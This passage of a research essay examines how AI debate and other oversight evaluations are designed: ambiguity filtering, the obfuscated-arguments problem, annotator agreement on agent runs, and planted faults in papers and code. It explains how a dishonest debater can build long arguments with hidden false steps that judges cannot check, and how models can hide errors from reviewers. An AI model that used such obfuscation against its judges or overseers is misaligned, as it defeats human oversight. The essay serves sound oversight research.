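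Using only tasks with agreed answers also excludes questions that no expert can answer. Experts can sometimes help score these questions, because someone who doesn't know the right answer may still know that one option is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such partial labels. In the simplest case, each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, each with equal probability. A wrong answer from the system then has a one in three chance of being the option ruled out. If q is the share of the system's answers that experts rule out, accuracy is 1 − 3q.

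The method gives noisier estimates than ordinary labels do. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the standard error with 100 questions is 7.5 points instead of 4, so the same precision takes about three and a half times as many questions. The method also fails when experts can't rule anything out, which may be the case for the safety judgments that concern Bowkis and colleagues.

Experimenters remove ambiguous questions because they lower the upper bound and add noise. A critic may worry that this removes the openings a dishonest expert would use. Barnes and Christiano did find debaters exploiting ambiguity, by making a vague statement and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. But their debates were about physics questions with definite answers, so a clear answer key does not prevent vague arguments. (Their remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved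 at the moment it made the statement.)

Filtering removes questions on which informed people disagree. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on such questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They could measure which side persuaded the judge, but not whether the judge was right. They also dropped 155 of their original 300 questions because at least one model changed its position when they reworded the question, so even this study of contested questions kept only those on which the models' positions were stable.

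Another problem is that developers train most models to be honest, so the models acting as experts may argue badly for wrong answers. Suppose the expert with the wrong answer concedes in 20% of debates, so the judge is always right in those, and that debate has no effect in the rest, where the judge is right 65% of the time. Accuracy would rise from 65% to 72% through concessions alone. Carro and colleagues tried to prevent this in their 2026 experiment by requiring each debater to stick to one general position. They feared that without this rule both sides might drift towards the same claim in different words.

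Supporters of debate can answer that the theory predicts weak arguments for wrong answers, because lies are supposed to be harder to defend. The 2025 experiment offers some evidence on how much of the weakness comes from the model instead. Its questions had no agreed right answer, yet models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. However, the judge was another language model and may have shared the debaters' opinions, in which case the popular side would tend to win whoever defended it. A second model rated the arguments that debaters made against their own views as better written than those they made for them, so the debaters weren't simply bad at arguing for positions they didn't hold.

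The inflation could be large, because GPT-4 defended wrong answers far less successfully than people did in the 2023 story experiment. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with models that have had no honesty training. Training debaters to win would be an even harder test.

### Arguments too long to check

Barnes and Christiano ran debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used, but could not counter one, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. In it, a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the false steps are.

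Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a computer can show to be composite, although nobody has publicly factored it. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by halving the range about 1,000 times. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest debater's proof must contain an error somewhere.

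Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They worried more about their physics questions, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, ten such claims would all be true only about once in 1,000 attempts. The debater therefore almost certainly has at least one false claim supporting the wrong answer, without knowing which claim it is.

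Spot checks rarely find a single false step in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is false and the judge examines ten at random, the chance of finding it is 1%. Rejecting every long argument would not work either, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest physics argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims can be only 74% sure that all of them are true.

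Short reading questions can hardly produce this problem. The honest expert has read the whole story, and a false claim about the plot usually conflicts with a passage the expert can find. Turns of a few hundred words are also too short for hundreds of interdependent claims. High accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that debate can handle obfuscation. In a better test, the experimenter would give the honest expert long derivations, each with one planted fault, and say only that the conclusion is false. The experimenter could then measure how often the expert finds the fault as the derivations get longer.

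Theorists have proposed rules under which obfuscation would not help a debater win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater can always win with a feasible amount of computation, but someone has to write out the entire argument in a form that people can check. For a program, this would mean explaining why every part of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is often impractical because the version people can check may be too long for an AI to write, even when the version an AI can check is short.

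Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the shortcuts but change who has to find the error. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An estimator who suspects a hidden flaw can give low probabilities without locating it, which is enough unless the prover can show that a particular probability is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

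An honest prover, however, can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. Suppose a conclusion holds only if ten independent steps are all true. Lowering the probability of each step from 99% to 90% cuts the conclusion's probability from 90% to 35%. If the conclusion instead needs any six of eleven independent pieces of evidence, the same change leaves its probability above 99.9%. The protocol rejects a true answer supported only by unstable arguments. The first published version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

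The protocol therefore accepts fewer false claims but rejects some true ones, so a test of it should report the two error rates separately. It is also unclear how many real questions have stable arguments. Eleven pieces of evidence give much less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but all rest on one mistaken theory of how models behave. They argue that existing debate protocols cannot satisfactorily combine such evidence.

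### When the answer is a long piece of work

A debate about a story has one question and one official answer. An AI agent that spends hours on a task leaves a record of many actions, and a judge might have to decide whether the task succeeded, where the agent went wrong or which steps were faulty. Each decision has its own unassisted accuracy and upper bound.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on success for 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. If both annotators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each is right 94% to 99% of the time. A perfect judge scored against one annotator's verdicts would also get 94% to 99%, so that is the upper bound on a judge's measured accuracy.

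Annotators agree much less about where a run failed. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer-science students looked for the step at which each failed run first went wrong. Pairs chose the same step only 40% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart in 38% of cases. If their mistakes were independent and rarely coincided, each student was right about 63% of the time, so even a judge who always knew the true step would match a single student's label only that often. The published labels are probably better, because a final review removed 60 doubtful runs out of 1,200. Three annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had similar trouble marking individual faulty steps, with agreement of 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

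Agreement can also overstate accuracy, because annotators may make the same mistake. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 seemingly successful runs from an existing dataset and found that 8 had been wrongly passed. In one, the annotators had accepted a picture of a phone screen when the task was to find one of a desktop screen. With only 30 runs, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, but even 14% would remove much of the apparent headroom.

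Sometimes the standard for a correct answer isn't fixed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Of ten attempts, one produced the expected list and five were wrong. Three others produced reasonable lists in a way the researchers had not foreseen, and in the last the participant noticed an error and decided that it didn't matter. The success rate is 10% if only the expected list counts and 50% if these other four attempts count too. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted during the task.

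Judging time is another difficulty. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 65,100 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words, which would take over three hours to read. A comparison with 100 judgments per group would need about 650 hours. The researchers therefore had a language model mark likely errors first, and people checked and corrected its suggestions. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) spent 20 to 30 minutes per run, and those for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12, but they too were shown a model's findings.

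These labels may be good, but they did not come from unassisted people. A model therefore partly sets the upper bound in an experiment that uses them, and annotators who see a model's verdict may lean towards it. For long runs, it makes more sense to report unassisted accuracy at a stated time limit, such as 20 minutes, than as a single figure. Time can also be a result. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that helped people find errors faster but had no clear effect on accuracy. With 12 participants, the study would have missed all but a large effect. More worryingly, people who overlooked an error were more confident in the agent when they used the new display.

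### What reviewers find without help

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting faults in finished work, because they then know where the faults are. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews controlled trials of this kind in scientific publishing. Human peer reviewers in these trials found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses, and training them made little difference.

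Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors included wrong signs in equations, numbers that didn't match and claims that a cited paper didn't support. They tested three leading models, first with a one-sentence request for a referee's report and then with 978 lines of instructions.

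In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were so obvious that models found nearly all of them, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting important information. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a language-model checker looked for 90 mistakes planted in AI papers.

| Study | Material | Reviewer | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
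| *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* | Manuscripts in several trials | People | 25–33% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics papers | One model, short request | 12–61% |
| | | One model, long instructions | 37–61% |
| | Machine-learning papers | One model, short request | 11–64% |
| | | One model, long instructions | 51–81% |
| Litvak | Psychology papers | Models and commercial tools | 30–71% |
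| *To Err Is Human* | AI papers | Model-based checker | 60% |

In the table, a model judge's unassisted score depends heavily on its instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11% of the errors in machine-learning papers with the short request and 51% with the long one. An experimenter who used the short request as the baseline could mistake the benefit of clear instructions for the benefit of a protocol. The table doesn't show that models are better reviewers than humans, because the human and model figures come from different papers and errors.

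The upper bound is uncertain here too. The systems in Litvak's study together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. A careful reviewer might ask about this, but many sound papers don't include such a statement. The upper bound is 93% or 100%, depending on whether we should expect a reviewer to notice such deletions.

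Code reviewers face a similar range. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects and remained highly confident, partly because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem. An experiment with only visible failures would have had little room for improvement and would not have shown how people handle hidden defects, which are more dangerous.

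### Designs that ease the trade-off

Using several levels of difficulty protects a study against a wrong guess about judges' baseline accuracy. Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each paper, with errors ranging from subtle to blatant, and kept one copy unaltered to count false alarms. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, and the weakest missed most of the blatant ones, so the same papers could distinguish reviewers of very different ability. However, dividing the errors into levels makes each estimate less precise. Each combination of error type and severity appeared about 15 times per field, which gives a standard error of 13 points at a detection rate of 50%, or about 6.5 points if the four error types are pooled. The severity labels are also not comparable across types, so a subtle error in a citation may be harder to find than a subtle one in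 an equation.

Testing a small sample of the questions that the filter removed would show whether a gain extends beyond the selected ones. Suppose a filter keeps 30% of questions, and debate raises accuracy by 15 points on those. If debate adds 2 points on the rest, the overall gain is about 6 points. If it lowers accuracy by 5 points on the rest, perhaps because debaters talk judges out of obvious answers, the overall gain is 1 point. With 100 extra judgments per condition and judges who start near 90%, the margin of error on the excluded questions is about 8 points. A sample of that size could reveal serious harm but could not reliably distinguish these two cases. Some of the excluded questions will also have doubtful answers, which researchers would need to check.

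Researchers can use planted faults to measure how much a reviewer misses, and natural faults to measure how many of its warnings are correct. *To Err Is Human* used both. Its checker raised 316 possible mistakes in 60 unaltered papers, and researchers checked each one and confirmed 263, or 83%. Checking every warning by hand is slow, and it can't reveal natural mistakes that the checker missed. The checker caught 60% of planted mistakes. If it caught natural ones at the same rate, the papers contained about seven each, but nobody knows whether the rates are the same. Litvak considers weighting each type of error by how rarely reviewers find it, and notes that this doesn't work for types that no reviewer finds.

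Planted faults may also be easier to find than the faults that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that people are least likely to catch. Suppose 80% of faults are easy to see and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other 20% are hard and reviewers catch 10%. The reviewers then find 74% of all faults. If developers remove those faults, a second group with the same catch rates will find only 35% of what remains. An experimenter could reproduce this by planting faults that have already survived one review, or by asking a model to hide errors, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Both take more work than random edits, and errors that a model hides on request may be easier to find than those left by training.

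Engels and colleagues plotted results against the gap between judge and expert, which shows whether a protocol weakens as that gap grows. Recchia and colleagues also call for tests across a range of problem difficulties and model abilities. But each point on the curve needs a full comparison. At a starting accuracy of 75%, detecting a protocol that halves errors takes about 150 judgments per group, so five points with two groups per point would take about 1,500 judgments. Models can supply these cheaply. With people, the experimenter would have to recruit groups with different amounts of training and first test each group without help.

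The curve may look different on another task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model's reaction to another's answers revealed which were wrong. On trivia questions, stronger checkers did better (a correlation of 0.63 with the capability gap, p = 0.03). On MMLU's broad exam questions and on school mathematics, the gap made no significant difference. One significant result in three is weak evidence for any particular pattern, but it is reason enough not to extend a curve from one task to another. Even on a single task, the curve can be measured only where someone can supply reference answers.
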